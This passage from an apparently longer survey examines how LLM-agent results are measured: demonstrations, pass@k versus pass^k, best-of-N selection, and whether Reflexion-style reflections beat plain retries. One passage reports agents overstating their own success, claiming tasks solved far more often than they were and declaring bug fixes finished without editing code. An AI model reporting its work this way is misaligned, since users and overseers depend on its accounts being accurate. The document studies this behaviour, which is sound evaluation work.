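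The damage seems to come from how the model uses an example. Demonstrations became useful when Wang, Liang and colleagues had the model first compare the example problem with the question, then extract a general method, and then solve the question with the example's solution hidden. With a further round of self-correction, a 7B reasoning model scored 12 points higher on AIME than it did without examples.

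Other papers report similar findings. *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, a 2025 study of strong models, reports that eight retrieved examples mostly did no better than none, and that they mainly served to set the format of the answer. In *Absurd World* (2026), which tests models on absurd versions of everyday situations, the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 scored 100% without examples and between 88% and 98% with them. A report on a base model, *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), describes using prompts without examples for harder problems, because examples can limit how long the model reasons.

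Examples can still help a current model when it has no room to reason. *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs* (2026) uses a puzzle in which the model must infer how words are arranged on a hidden map and name the word two steps to the right. The prompt forbade any explanation, and answers were limited to 16 tokens. GPT-6.1-Terra, a recent OpenAI model, improved substantially when given examples and passed 80% accuracy with 32 of them.

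These are mostly questions with a single answer, so the results carry over only partly to agents. A mathematics problem contains everything needed to solve it, so a strong model can manage without a demonstration. ALFWorld has arbitrary rules that a model can't work out by reasoning, but a demonstration can include them. A demonstration therefore probably still helps many agents there, especially small ones.

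The zero-shot setting is likely harder, but this isn't certain, because removing a demonstration has raised the score for several agents and models. Kadu and Krishnan ran GPT-5, a reasoning model, at medium reasoning effort and never with a demonstration. The lack of one may have lowered ReflexGrad's score on GPT-5 by several points or by almost nothing. Without a run that includes a demonstration, there is no sound basis for adding points to ReflexGrad's score when comparing it with agents that had one.

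### How solved examples reach a "zero-shot" agent

An agent with no demonstrations in its prompt may still have learned from solved tasks, and fine-tuning is the most powerful way to learn from them. Chen and colleagues trained their agent on about 2,800 solved tasks from three benchmarks, plus 708 in which a stronger model had corrected mistakes, and then tested it zero-shot. They gave each untrained model one demonstration because it would have struggled without one.

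The trained agent solved 71.9% of the unseen ALFWorld tasks, while GPT-4 solved 38.1% and untrained LLaMA2-7B solved none with its one demonstration. Like A3T, the trained agent had seen far more solved ALFWorld tasks than any prompt could hold, although its test looks harder from the labels alone.

Training on demonstrations can even make up for having almost no general knowledge. *ZeroHero* (2026) describes agents trained from scratch on solved tasks. The smallest has 5 million parameters, compared with 7 billion for LLaMA2-7B. One benchmark is a version of ALFWorld in which the agent may have to ask what an ambiguous instruction means. An agent with 10 million parameters completed 5.2% of these tasks after training on the smallest set of demonstrations and 67.2% after training on the largest.

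The actions that solved tasks leave out can matter as much as the ones they include. In *Plancraft*, fine-tuning on 1,145 solved tasks raised Llama 3.1 8B's score from 4% to 40%. The solutions used only the two basic commands for moving and smelting items. When Dagan and colleagues gave the trained agent access to the recipe search, the agent hardly ever used it and scored 41%. The much larger Llama 3.3 70B, with no training on the game, scored 67% with the recipe search and two examples.

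Hand-written rules take less effort to provide than demonstrations. Zhang and colleagues call their main robot tests zero-shot, but each prompt included a "task recipe" from the benchmark's wiki, which describes the task and the stages that earn points without giving the movements. The prompt also advised the model to use the camera on an idle arm to inspect the work area. In one run, GPT-6 Astra moved its free arm to look at a rack that a tube was hiding from the other camera. Zhang and colleagues note that this followed the advice in the prompt and doesn't show that the model discovered the technique itself. They compared the results with those of the 40 robot control systems on the public leaderboard, which had not received the wiki text.

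Telling an agent in one sentence that only the microwave heats things in ALFWorld would supply the fact that ReflexGrad most obviously lacked, and the agent would still count as zero-shot. Kadu and Krishnan consider whether their own system has a hidden source of such facts. The model that scores progress after each step receives only the task, the last action and the text before and after it, with no rules of the game. But they point out that the model may have been trained on ALFWorld's documentation, in which case its scores could steer the agent towards the microwave. They are somewhat reassured that ReflexGrad added about as much on Qwen-3-8B as on GPT-5, which presumably has more knowledge of the benchmark. This is weak evidence, though, because both models could have been trained on the same documentation.

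A program can also look up solved tasks while the agent is working. *Self-Generated In-Context Examples Improve LLM Agents for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (2025) describes an agent that saves its own successful runs and retrieves the most relevant ones at each decision. These runs are demonstrations even though nobody wrote them by hand. On ALFWorld, using them raised the success rate more than replacing GPT-4o-mini with the larger GPT-4o did. Kadu and Krishnan cite another retrieval system, ExpRAG, which reached 83.6% on ALFWorld. They acknowledge that this is close to their GPT-5 result and that ExpRAG's method is much simpler.

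With retrieval, the timing of an example matters as well as its content. *Recursive Video In-Context Learning for Agentic Robot* (2026) points out that a robot agent makes tens to hundreds of decisions in an episode, so the designer has to choose which part of a demonstration to show and when. A bad choice can greatly reduce the success rate. In early tests of ReflexGrad, Kadu and Krishnan inserted memories of earlier attempts into the prompt that splits a task into subgoals. The prompt included an instruction to learn from failures, but some of the memories were of successes. The model produced subgoals for the wrong task, and the success rate fell from about 78% to about zero.

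## How much does counting several trials raise a success rate?

In several tests from 2026, counting a task as solved if any of three to five attempts succeeded raised the success rate by 8 to 25 points over a single attempt. The gain depends mostly on how much the tasks differ in difficulty, so the first-trial rate alone doesn't predict it. It also depends on what is counted. Kadu and Krishnan called the older agents' scores "aggregate", which could mean any of several figures calculated from the same runs.

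### Different figures from the same runs

Suppose an agent attempts five tasks four times each, with a reset and no memory between trials. A 1 marks a success.

| Task | Trial 1 | Trial 2 | Trial 3 | Trial 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| C | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| D | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| E | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Let r_ij be 1 if trial j of task i succeeds and 0 if it fails, with N tasks and T trials. *pass@k* is the chance that at least one of k trials succeeds, and *pass^k* (pronounced "pass hat k") is the chance that all k succeed.

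| Figure | Formula | Result here |
|---|---|---|
| Mean over trials | Σ_i Σ_j r_ij / (N·T) | 40% |
| Cumulative success, SR@T | (1/N) Σ_i max_j r_ij | 80% |
| Last-trial success | (1/N) Σ_i r_iT | 40% |
| Best of T runs | max_j (1/N) Σ_i r_ij | 60% |
| pass@2 | see below | 57% |
| pass^2 | see below | 23% |
| pass^4 | (1/N) Σ_i min_j r_ij | 20% |

An author could truthfully report a success rate anywhere from 20% to 80% for this agent. ReflexGrad's 88.1% belongs in the first row of this table and Reflexion's 97% in the second.

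Last-trial success is a useful measure for agents that are supposed to learn. If an agent learns nothing from earlier trials, its last trial should go about as well as its first, but its cumulative success rate still rises.

A *majority vote* instead combines T answers to each question by submitting the most common one, and the score is the share of questions where that answer is correct. In the ReAct paper, Yao and colleagues raised the accuracy of step-by-step reasoning on HotPotQA from 29.4% to 33.4% by voting over 21 answers per question. This method doesn't apply to ALFWorld, because its tasks have no final answer to vote on. Success there depends on the state of the room, such as whether the plate is on the table.

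Voting can also make results worse. If a model gives the right answer 40% of the time and the same wrong answer 60% of the time, a majority vote over three answers is right only 35% of the time, and larger votes do worse. Bay and Yearick (2026) prove in *When More Sampling Hurts* that the vote settles on the model's most common answer as the number of samples grows. They examined 256 answers from Llama-3.2-1B, a very small model from 2024, to each of 500 mathematics problems. A single answer was right about 27% of the time and the vote levelled off at 45%, but the 256 answers included a correct one for 88% of the problems. Reporting the 88% as a success rate assumes that somebody can recognise the correct answer.

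### How to estimate pass@k and pass^k

*Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021), the paper that introduced OpenAI's programming model Codex, gives the standard formula for pass@k. The obvious method, running each task k times and counting the tasks solved at least once, gives noisy results. In the example above, the first two trials together solve four of the five tasks, while the last two solve only two.

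Chen, Tworek and colleagues therefore generated 200 programs per problem, more than the k they wanted to report on. If c of n attempts at a task succeed, the estimate for that task is

pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts from n. The fraction is the share of those choices that contain only failures. Task C above has one success in four trials. Three of the six possible pairs of trials contain only failures, so its pass@2 is 1 − 3/6, or 50%. The average over the five tasks is 57%.

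Chen, Tworek and colleagues show that 1 − (1 − c/n)^k is a biased estimate of pass@k. Suppose an agent solves a task half the time, so its true pass@2 is 75%. With two attempts, this estimate is 0%, 75% or 100%, depending on whether none, one or both succeed. These results have probabilities of ¼, ½ and ¼, so the estimate averages 62.5%. The unbiased formula gives 0%, 100% or 100%, which averages 75%.

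Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, introduced pass^k for simulated customer service, in which an agent handles returns or changes flight bookings under a company's rules. The estimate for each task is

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

τ-bench argues that pass@k suits problems where one good solution is enough, such as programming with reliable tests, while an agent that serves customers has to get the same request right every time. GPT-4o solved about 61% of the benchmark's retail tasks on a single trial, but only about 25% on all eight trials.

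Both formulas treat the trials as interchangeable. That is reasonable for retries without memory, but not for Reflexion, where the agent has notes in trial 5 that it lacked in trial 1. *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) describes a cruder misuse, in which n is the number of test cases for one program instead of the number of programs.

### Why differences between tasks matter

If an agent solves a task with probability p on each independent trial, it fails all T trials with probability (1−p)^T. Its chance of at least one success is therefore

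1 − (1−p)^T

For a whole benchmark, the success rate over T trials is the average of each task's chance of at least one success. *More Bang for the Buck* (2026) writes this as 1 − E[(1−p)^T], where p is a task's success rate on a single trial and E is the average over tasks. Putting the average p into the formula for a single task usually gives a much higher number.

Two hypothetical agents both solve 47.5% of tasks on the first trial. The even agent has a 47.5% chance of solving each task, while the uneven agent has a 90% chance on half the tasks and a 5% chance on the other half.

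| Trials | Even agent | Uneven agent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47.5% | 47.5% |
| 2 | 72.4% | 54.4% |
| 5 | 96.0% | 61.3% |
| 12 | over 99.9% | 73.0% |

After 12 trials the even agent leads by 27 points, although both agents do equally well on a first trial and neither learns from earlier ones. The uneven agent has little to gain on the easy half of the tasks, which it usually solves on the first trial, and even 12 trials give it only a 46% chance of solving each hard task. If an agent has to succeed on every one of three trials, the uneven agent leads instead, solving 36.5% of tasks compared with 10.7% for the even agent.

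Bay and Yearick prove that no agent can exceed the cumulative success of one that has the same average success rate and is equally likely to succeed on every task. They also prove that, for a given average, spreading the tasks further apart in difficulty can only lower cumulative success.

Real tasks often vary widely in difficulty. Chen, Tworek and colleagues give three programming problems that Codex solved with probabilities of 90%, 17% and 0.5%, an average of 36%. With 12 attempts at each, the chances of at least one success would be nearly 100%, 89% and 6%, an average of 65%. If Codex had a 36% chance of solving each problem on a single attempt, the average after 12 attempts would be 99.5%.

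Recent agents show the same pattern. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran coding agents ten times on each of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of reported problems in real software. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) reports five runs on 87 tasks. *CUA-SWE* (2026) tests agents on visual software, such as games, and starts every attempt in a fresh workspace. The table's "equal tasks" column shows what the formula would give if every task had the average success rate.

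| Test | Attempts (k) | One attempt | Any of k | Any of k, if equal tasks | All k |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE-preview, SWE-bench Verified | 5 | 34.4% | 52.9% | 88% | 15.5% |
| Devstral-2, SWE-bench Verified | 5 | 63.5% | 76.2% | 99% | 49.1% |
| *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* | 5 | 19.3% | 27.6% | 66% | 13.8% |
| *CUA-SWE*, games | 3 | 37.9% | 62.1% | 76% | |

In every row, repeated attempts helped much less than they would have if all tasks were equally difficult. The gain can also shrink quickly. On the games, the agent solved 11 tasks on the first attempt, six more on the second and only one more on the third.

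Retrying without memory works because identical runs can go differently. Bjarnason and colleagues describe two runs of the model Qwen3-32B on the same problem in Django, a framework for building websites. Even with the temperature, which controls the randomness of the output, set to zero, the model's reasoning was identical only for the first 93 tokens (word fragments). In one run, the model then planned to search for the relevant class, searched a single file, and later inserted its code in the wrong place. In the other, it planned to check the source code, searched the whole directory, and fixed the problem.

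### Why a 12-trial score can't be converted back

The first-trial success rate can't be calculated from the cumulative rate either. An agent that solves 97% of tasks within 12 independent trials could have a first-trial rate anywhere from about 25% to 97%. The rate is 97% if the agent always solves the same 97% of tasks and never solves the rest, and about 25% if all tasks are equally hard for it.

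Learning between trials widens the range further. An agent could fail every task on its first trial, learn from its notes, and still reach 97%, so even the lower limit of 25% doesn't apply to Reflexion. Its score on trial 1 has to come from the logs or a new run.

### The best of six prompts

ReAct's 71% on ALFWorld is an aggregate too, because it is the best score from six prompts, the worst of which scored 48%. All six used *greedy decoding*, in which the model always outputs the most probable next token, so the 23-point spread comes mainly from which two solved examples the prompt contained and their order.

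A user who picked one of the six prompts without seeing the test scores should expect about 57%, their average. The best prompt may be better than the others, but chance may also have raised its score on these 134 tasks, and it would probably score somewhat lower on new ones.

Yao and colleagues seem to have made a second selection in the table, probably by choosing the best prompt separately for each column. The "best of 6" row gives ReAct 92% on Pick & Place, 58% on cleaning, 96% on heating, 86% on cooling, 78% on examining in light and 41% on tasks with two objects. Weighted by the number of tasks of each type, these rates average about 75% over the 134 tasks, which is more than the 71% in the last column. For the agent without thoughts, the same calculation gives 64%, compared with 45% in the last column. Neither row should therefore be read as the results of a single agent.

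The older trained agent's result in that table is a "best of 8", so Yao and colleagues applied the favourable selection to a baseline as well as to their own method. They point out that ReAct's worst prompt, at 48%, beat the best result of both the trained agent (37%) and the agent without thoughts (45%). This is a stronger argument for ReAct than the 71%, because it doesn't depend on selecting ReAct's best result.

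Picking the best of several runs also raises the reported success rate, even when every run uses the same setup. DeepSWE-preview's ten runs with the same setup scored between 31.6% and 37.0%, and the best was 2.6 points above the mean.

### Who decides that a trial failed?

Retrying until success requires a way to know when to stop. ALFWorld doesn't signal failure, so Shinn and colleagues detected it with their rule about repeated commands and long runs. They also tried having a GPT model judge the transcript. Wrongly judging a run a failure does little harm here, since the program only resets a game that the agent hadn't yet won.

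On HotPotQA the agent had much more help. After each trial, the program compared the agent's answer with the reference answer and reported whether they matched exactly. The agent retried questions it had answered incorrectly until it had failed three times in a row. It never retried a question it had answered correctly, so its score could not fall.

Suppose a program guesses at random on a test with four options per question and is told after each guess whether it was right. It would solve 97% of the questions within 12 tries, even if it forgot every earlier guess. A person asking a real question usually can't give this feedback because they don't have the answer to check against.

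Shinn and colleagues used a stricter standard for programming. They argue that methods that debug programs against the benchmark's real tests can no longer report their results as pass@1. Their agent wrote its own tests instead.

Some real tasks do come with a usable signal of whether an attempt succeeded. Bay and Yearick's examples are code with a test suite, a proof with a proof checker and a numerical answer with a key. Extra attempts can help a lot in such cases. In *AI Agents That Matter*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2024) cite the programming system AlphaCode, whose accuracy rose from nearly 0% to over 15% with 1,000 attempts and over 30% with a million. They call retrying one of the "scientifically meaningless methods" that can raise accuracy, and don't count such gains as progress in agent design.

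The signal also has to be reliable. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) examines repeated attempts when wrong programs can pass the tests. The model solves the easy tasks within a few attempts. After that, it is mostly working on hard tasks, where a program that passes is more likely to be wrong. With a penalty for wrong programs, extra attempts soon did more harm than good.

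Without an outside check, the agent has to judge its own work, and it tends to be too optimistic. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, had three frontier models of the time solve 100 difficult programming tasks and then review the solutions.

| Model | Average estimate of success | Actual success |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 73% | 35% |
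| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% |

Across the models, the reviewers gave 72% of the failed solutions at least a 70% chance of being correct. An agent that retried only when its reviewer had doubts would not have retried most of its failures. Telling the reviewer to look for bugs reduced that share from 72% to 45%. Web agents were also overconfident in *StressWeb* (2026), which made the web environment less predictable. They claimed success up to 5.3 times as often as they achieved it.

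Even a good detector of wrong answers may not help much. In *Detection Is Not Enough* (2026), a detector flagged 540 of a model's answers to 1,319 questions, and 473 of the flagged answers were wrong. The model then answered the flagged questions again. It corrected 58 wrong answers but changed 50 of the 67 right ones to wrong, for a net gain of eight correct answers. Measured by cumulative success, the gain would have been 58, because a task counts as solved once any attempt has solved it.

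Retrying also requires resetting the situation, which many real tasks don't allow. *AssetOpsBench* (2025), a benchmark for industrial equipment maintenance, uses pass^k on the grounds that random retries are impractical in that setting. A cumulative score fairly predicts an agent's usefulness only if the user can check the result and start again.

### How agent papers reported repeated runs in 2025 and 2026

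Bjarnason and colleagues found that most papers report pass@1 from a single run per task, and that few state the number of runs. A reported pass@1 can therefore be either the result of a single run or a mean over many. The two have the same expected value, but the mean is less noisy. *AssetOpsBench* argues for pass^k but by default reports pass^1, which is the ordinary success rate.

Several benchmarks from 2026 report more than one figure:

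- *ORAgentBench* (2026), which covers planning problems from operations research, gives the mean, pass@3 and pass^3 for three runs of one agent. Its pass@3 was 15 to 19 points above the mean.
- *Claw-Eval* (2026) reports the average score together with pass@k and pass^k, and treats the last two as upper and lower bounds on performance.
- *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) compares the average success rate with the share of tasks solved on every run.
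- *SEATauBench* (2026), a version of the customer-service tests in Southeast Asian languages, reports the mean and the ratio of pass^3 to it.

Repeated runs can reveal differences that don't show in an average or a best score. In *AgentLens* (2026), the overall quality scores from five identical runs of a coding agent had a standard deviation of only 0.94 on a scale of 100. Yet of the 32 scenarios, the agent passed 15 every time, failed one every time and had mixed results on the other 16. Its success rate would be 97% if one pass in five were enough and 47% if all five had to pass. In *SaaS-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on business software, two models had the same best score of 0.80 on an expense task, but one of them couldn't repeat it reliably.

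*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) proposes a separate measure of consistency. For each task, it computes (2p̂ − 1)², where p̂ is the success rate over repeated runs, and then averages the results across tasks. A task scores 1 if its runs all succeed or all fail, and 0 if half of them succeed. The uneven agent described earlier would score about 0.73 and the even agent almost 0, although their first-trial success rates are identical.

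*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) treats success on one attempt, success with retries and success on every attempt as separate measures, but their labels are easy to confuse. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) quotes GPT-4o's results on the retail tasks as 61% pass@1 and 25% pass@8. The second label must be wrong, because allowing eight attempts instead of one can't lower the success rate. The 25% is pass^8, the share of tasks solved on all eight attempts. Comparing it with another agent's actual pass@8 would set the share of tasks one agent solves every time against the share the other solves at least once.

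## Does learning between trials add anything beyond another chance?

Sometimes it does, but a multi-trial score alone doesn't show how much. An agent that fails, writes a reflection and then succeeds has had both a reflection and a second attempt, and the second attempt might have been enough. Retry without memory separates the two, because the agent gets the same number of trials but reads nothing from the earlier ones. The gain from T trials then splits into two parts:

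SR@T with reflections − SR@1 = (SR@T with plain retries − SR@1) + (SR@T with reflections − SR@T with plain retries)

The first part is the value of extra chances, which can't be negative if both agents share the same first trial. The second part is the value of learning. It can be negative because a wrong reflection may leave an agent worse off than no reflection.

### Reflexion's own baseline

Shinn and colleagues ran an ALFWorld baseline in which the agent retried tasks without reflections. It stopped improving between trials 6 and 7, while Reflexion kept solving new tasks. They report that Reflexion finished 22 points ahead, which implies that plain retries solved about 75% of tasks.

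The baseline had the same demonstrations as the original Reflexion and could also retry, yet it finished 22 points behind. This counts against Kadu and Krishnan's view that the original Reflexion did so much better than their own version only because of demonstrations and extra trials. At least with GPT-3, the reflections themselves seem to have mattered a lot.

The baseline did even worse on HotPotQA, where agents without reflections never solved a question they had missed on the first trial. Shinn and colleagues also tested whether the agent needed a reflection or only the transcript of its latest trial. Adding a reflection raised accuracy by 8 points more than adding the transcript alone.

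Reflexion didn't significantly outperform ReAct on WebShop, a simulated online shop where the agent has to find and buy a product that matches a request. Shinn and colleagues stopped the experiment after four trials because they saw no improvement. They concluded that Reflexion can't solve tasks that require a lot of exploration.

### Simple retries on programming problems

In 2024, Kapoor and colleagues compared several elaborate agents with simple retries on HumanEval. Their *retry* baseline called GPT-4 up to five times, stopping when a program passed the example tests in the problem description. *Warming* did the same but raised the temperature from 0 to 0.5 over the five attempts to make them more varied. The elaborate agents included LDB, which debugs a program by following its execution step by step, and LATS, which searches a tree of candidate programs.

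| Method, all with GPT-4 | Accuracy | Cost of all 164 problems |
|---|---|---|
| Single attempt | 89.6% | $1.93 |
| Retry | 92.0% | $2.51 |
| Warming | 93.2% | $2.45 |
| Reflexion | 87.8% | $3.90 |
| LATS | 88.0% | $134.50 |
| LDB | 93.3% | $6.36 |

Warming matched the best elaborate agent at less than half the cost. Reflexion scored lower than a single attempt, including when Kapoor and colleagues repeated the test with older versions of GPT-4.

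The comparison shows that the elaborate agents weren't worth their price on HumanEval. It is weaker evidence about reflection, because Reflexion was limited to two iterations and wrote its own tests, while the retry baseline had five attempts and was given the example tests. The benchmark was also nearly solved already, so there was little room to improve. Kapoor and colleagues left open whether reflection would help on harder programming tasks.

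In *Are Retrials All You Need?*, Potamitis and Arora (2025) gave each method the same amount of money instead of the same number of trials, and let it retry unsolved problems until the money ran out. On HumanEval, HotPotQA and a number puzzle called Game of 24, asking the model to reason step by step, with retries, beat Reflexion. However, Potamitis and Arora expect Reflexion to overtake it on HumanEval with a larger budget, because the simple methods levelled off early on that benchmark.

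They also found that retries worked better on Game of 24 at a higher temperature. A retry baseline depends on varied attempts, so running it at a low temperature can weaken it and make a learning method look better than it is.

### VRL-Bench: the same failures, with and without notes

*VRL-Bench* (Bai, Miao and colleagues, 2026) provides the most careful comparison so far. All methods share the same recorded first trial on each task. If it fails, each method gets up to five more trials and stops at its first success. Every method has the same limit on actions per trial, and none can return to an intermediate state to try another action.

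They tested three models on two benchmarks. MiniWoB consists of small web tasks, such as logging in or booking a flight. They used 640 cases from 64 task types, and each new trial used a new instance of the same type. On WebShop they used 100 shopping goals, and each new trial repeated the same goal. In the table, the first-trial rates follow from the number of shared failures, and the last column gives 95% confidence intervals.

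| Benchmark and model | First trial | Retry, 6 trials | Reflexion, 6 trials | Reflexion minus retry, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniWoB, DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 75.5% | 87.3% | 88.9% | +1.6 (−0.6 to +4.1) |
| MiniWoB, GPT-5.4 nano | 61.7% | 82.5% | 85.9% | +3.4 (−0.3 to +8.1) |
| MiniWoB, GLM-4.7-FlashX | 62.3% | 82.5% | 81.2% | −1.3 (−3.3 to +0.8) |
| WebShop, DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 39% | 45% | 51% | +6 (0 to +12) |
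| WebShop, GPT-5.4 nano | 28% | 39% | 55% | +16 (+8 to +25) |
| WebShop, GLM-4.7-FlashX | 33% | 50% | 46% | −4 (−12 to +4) |

On MiniWoB, almost all of the improvement came from having more chances. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, plain retries recovered 76 of the 157 first-trial failures and Reflexion recovered 86. Learning mattered more on WebShop with GPT-5.4 nano, where retries added 11 points and reflections added another 16. That 16-point gain is the only one of the six differences between Reflexion and retries that is clearly above zero, and neither of Reflexion's two losses is clearly below zero. The gain is surprising because Shinn and colleagues had given up on WebShop.

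Bai and colleagues also tested two newer ways of keeping notes. One, adapted from ACE, adds entries to a growing playbook. It scored higher than retry in five of the six settings, clearly so in three, but scored 45% against 50% on WebShop with GLM-4.7-FlashX. The other, adapted from Dynamic Cheatsheet, rewrites a single sheet of notes after each failure. It scored lower than retry in four settings, and clearly lower with GLM-4.7-FlashX, by 3.3 points on MiniWoB and 11 on WebShop.

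VEX² has the model list several rival plans after each failure and divide the remaining trials among them. It beat retry in all six settings, by 1.6 to 17 points, and four of these gains were clearly above zero. Only its developers have tested VEX² under these rules, so the result needs replication.

The comparison has several limits:

- The three models are small, inexpensive ones. In a separate MiniWoB run with GLM-5.1, Reflexion scored 90.5% and retry 89.1%, but the cases were different too.
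- The methods had equal numbers of trials but not equal numbers of tokens. On WebShop, Reflexion used between 2.1 and 3.6 times as many tokens per goal as retry. For the same expense, retry could have had more trials, and Bai and colleagues didn't test how far that would have closed the gap.
- ACE and Dynamic Cheatsheet were designed to carry lessons from one task to the next, including lessons from successes. The adapted versions see only failures on the current task, so their scores say little about the original methods.
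- The intervals reflect variation between tasks, not between repeated runs, and they have no correction for the 18 comparisons with retry.

### How a reflection can lead an agent away from the answer

A failed trial usually has several possible explanations, and the model may pick the wrong one. In its first trial on one WebShop goal, the agent bought a kosher sea salt that met only part of the request. With Reflexion, the agent bought the same salt in all five remaining trials. VEX² started from the same failure, tried two other products and succeeded on trial 4. On another goal, the agent with reflections failed all six trials, while an agent that simply retried happened to choose a different product and succeeded on trial 2.

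*Honest Lying* (Dixit, Kamal and Oates, 2026) found a more extreme version of this in logs of Reflexion on ALFWorld, run with GPT-3.5. In 16 tasks, at least half of the later reflections were near-copies of earlier ones. None of the 121 reflections on these tasks mentioned the object the agent was supposed to find. In one task, the agent had to put a cool mug in a coffee machine, but all 14 reflections were about a tomato and a microwave. The game restated the correct task at every reset, but the agent still followed its reflections.

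When Dixit and colleagues wiped the memory before each trial, the agent solved two of the 16 tasks on its first attempt. Those two had taken seven and eight trials with reflections. The agent didn't solve the other 14 in ten trials without memory, so bad reflections weren't the only problem for most of these tasks. The paper is unclear about how the original runs ended on those 14, because it gives the number of trials needed to solve each one but also lists none of them as solved.

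A simple calculation shows why reflections can help early and hurt later. Suppose a fresh attempt succeeds 20% of the time, half of reflections are right and raise the chance of success to 60%, and the other half are wrong and lower it to zero. The agent keeps the same reflection for all remaining trials. The table gives the chance of at least one success after the first failure, including for an agent that sees its reflection on a random three-quarters of trials.

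| Further trials | No reflection | Reflection always shown | Shown 75% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 30% | 28% |
| 2 | 36% | 42% | 42% |
| 3 | 49% | 47% | 51% |
| 5 | 67% | 49% | 60% |

The reflection helps if the agent gets one more trial, raising the average chance of success from 20% to 30%. Over five trials it does harm, because an agent with a wrong reflection never recovers from it. Hiding the reflection occasionally lets that agent try without it.

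Bai and colleagues ran an experiment much like this on the 134 ALFWorld tasks. After a shared first trial, GPT-4o-mini had up to five more. The program saved reflections as usual but sometimes withheld them from the agent. Cumulative success at the two extremes was:

| Reflections | Trial 1 | Trial 2 | Trial 3 | Trial 4 | Trial 5 | Trial 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always shown | 56.7% | 68.7% | 76.1% | 76.1% | 76.1% | 76.1% |
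| Never shown | 56.7% | 64.2% | 67.2% | 70.9% | 71.6% | 74.6% |

With reflections, the agent improved faster but solved no new tasks after trial 3, and by trial 6 the agent without them was only two tasks behind. Showing the reflections with a probability of 75% on each trial gave the best final result, 81.3%. Probabilities of 50% and 25% gave 77.6% and 76.1%.

The order of these final scores could easily be due to chance. The 75% schedule scored 6.7 points higher than never showing reflections, with an interval from −2.2 to +15.7, and its lead over always showing them was no clearer. Its lead over never showing them is more convincing when averaged over all six trials, at 7.1 points (0.9 to 13.3).

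On 100 HotPotQA questions, the agent with reflections scored one or two points higher than the agent without them on trials 2 to 4, but finished one point lower, at 49%. Retrying without reflections recovered 14 of the 64 questions missed on the first trial. Shinn and colleagues' baselines had recovered none, so one paper's retry baseline can't be used in place of another's.

Reflections also helped the agent avoid repeating failed attempts. In the ALFWorld action logs, the agent exactly repeated an earlier failed sequence of actions in about 38% of trials without reflections, but in only 11% with them. None of the 304 exact repeats succeeded, but about 80% of the trials with a changed sequence also failed.

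Bai and colleagues point out that different schedules solved different tasks. The best single schedule recovered 33 of the 58 first-trial failures, while all five together recovered 49. Some of that difference is again due to extra chances, because the five schedules together had up to 25 further trials per task, compared with five for a single schedule.

### What other recent comparisons found

Software repair is a better test of current practice than text games, since coding agents often retry with a record of their last failure. Ye, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *What Does a Repair Agent Gain from Remembering Its Failure?*, collected 181 failed attempts by GPT-5.4-mini to fix bugs in Python projects. They retried each one five times, once under each condition:

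| What the agent saw of the failed attempt | Bugs fixed | Difference from plain retry, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (plain retry) | 29.8% | |
| Transcript | 39.2% | +9.4 (−0.5 to +18.9) |
| Lesson written by the model | 37.2% | +7.2 (−2.3 to +17.4) |
| Automatic digest of the test errors | 35.4% | +5.5 (−1.2 to +12.8) |
| Lesson and digest | 39.8% | +9.9 (+1.5 to +19.1) |

Every kind of memory did better than no memory, but no difference was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The lesson did no better than the transcript it summarised, although it required an extra model call. By contrast, Shinn and colleagues found that adding a reflection to the transcript raised the score on HotPotQA by 8 points.

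Much of the benefit may have come from getting the agent to edit a source file at all. In 31% of plain retries, the agent never edited one, and often it declared the task finished instead. With the transcript, the share of retries with no edits was only 14%. Once the agent edited the right file, its success rate was similar with and without memory.

To test whether a warning would work as well as the transcript, Ye and colleagues also ran retries in which the agent learned only that an earlier attempt had failed. The warning had no significant effect. The agent fixed 12.2 percentage points more of the bugs with the transcript than with the warning. This difference was significant, though not with the larger GPT-5.4.

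Of the 71 successful repairs made with the transcript, 11 failed other tests that the official fix passes, compared with 3 of 54 for plain retries. Excluding these repairs reduces the transcript's lead over plain retries from 9.4 points to 5.0, while the lesson's lead stays at 7.2.

A retry can help even when the agent has not understood its mistake. In *Illusions of reflection*, Weatherhead, Salim and Belbasis (2025) asked eight leading models of the time to write new trick questions in the style of a psychological test, without copying existing ones. After a failure, the model either wrote advice to itself or was only told to replace the bad questions. The average share of valid questions rose from 23% to 44%. The instruction to replace them worked as well as two of the three kinds of advice, while the third, a written explanation of the error, worked somewhat better. Failed second attempts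 broke the same rule as the first in 85% of cases, more than the 75% expected by chance.

Memory also made little difference in *LongPuzzleBench* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026), where an early move can make a puzzle unsolvable without warning. When told that a board was lost, the agents restarted, but most reached another dead end, with or without a memory of the failed attempt.

*The Compliance Trap* (2026), which reports retries on 231 long tasks, provides the strongest evidence that memory adds something beyond another chance. For Qwen3.5-27B, a second attempt without memory raised success only from 22.5% to 25.1%, while one with helpful memory raised it to 53.7%. Two other models showed the same pattern. But the memory used was known to be helpful, and the advice an agent writes after its own failure may not be.

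Reflections can also be useful during training. *Experiential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains a model on pairs of attempts with a reflection in between. In a small grid game, the model learned more slowly and reached a lower final score when it received the transcript of the first attempt and a general instruction to try again instead of a reflection.

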